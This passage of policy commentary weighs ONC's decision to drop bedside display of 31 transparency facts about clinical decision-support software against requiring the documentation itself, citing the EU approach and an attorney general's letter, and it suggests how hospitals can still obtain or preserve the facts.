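On this evidence, ONC was probably right about the bedside screen but had too little information to judge the document behind it. A regulator can require the document without the screen. The EU's instructions for use, for example, go to the deploying organisation and need not be shown to clinicians while they work. ONC could have dropped the screen and still required that each hospital receive the 31 facts at purchase and after every major update. This would have removed some of the cost of building and testing the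 display while keeping the information available to the people most likely to use it. It would not have fixed the cards' content. In the letter, the attorney general argued for revising cards that readers find hard to use before abolishing them.

Hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, and a large health system may well get them. A small system can at least save copies of the cards in its current software before 28 December, to compare with the vendor's later claims.
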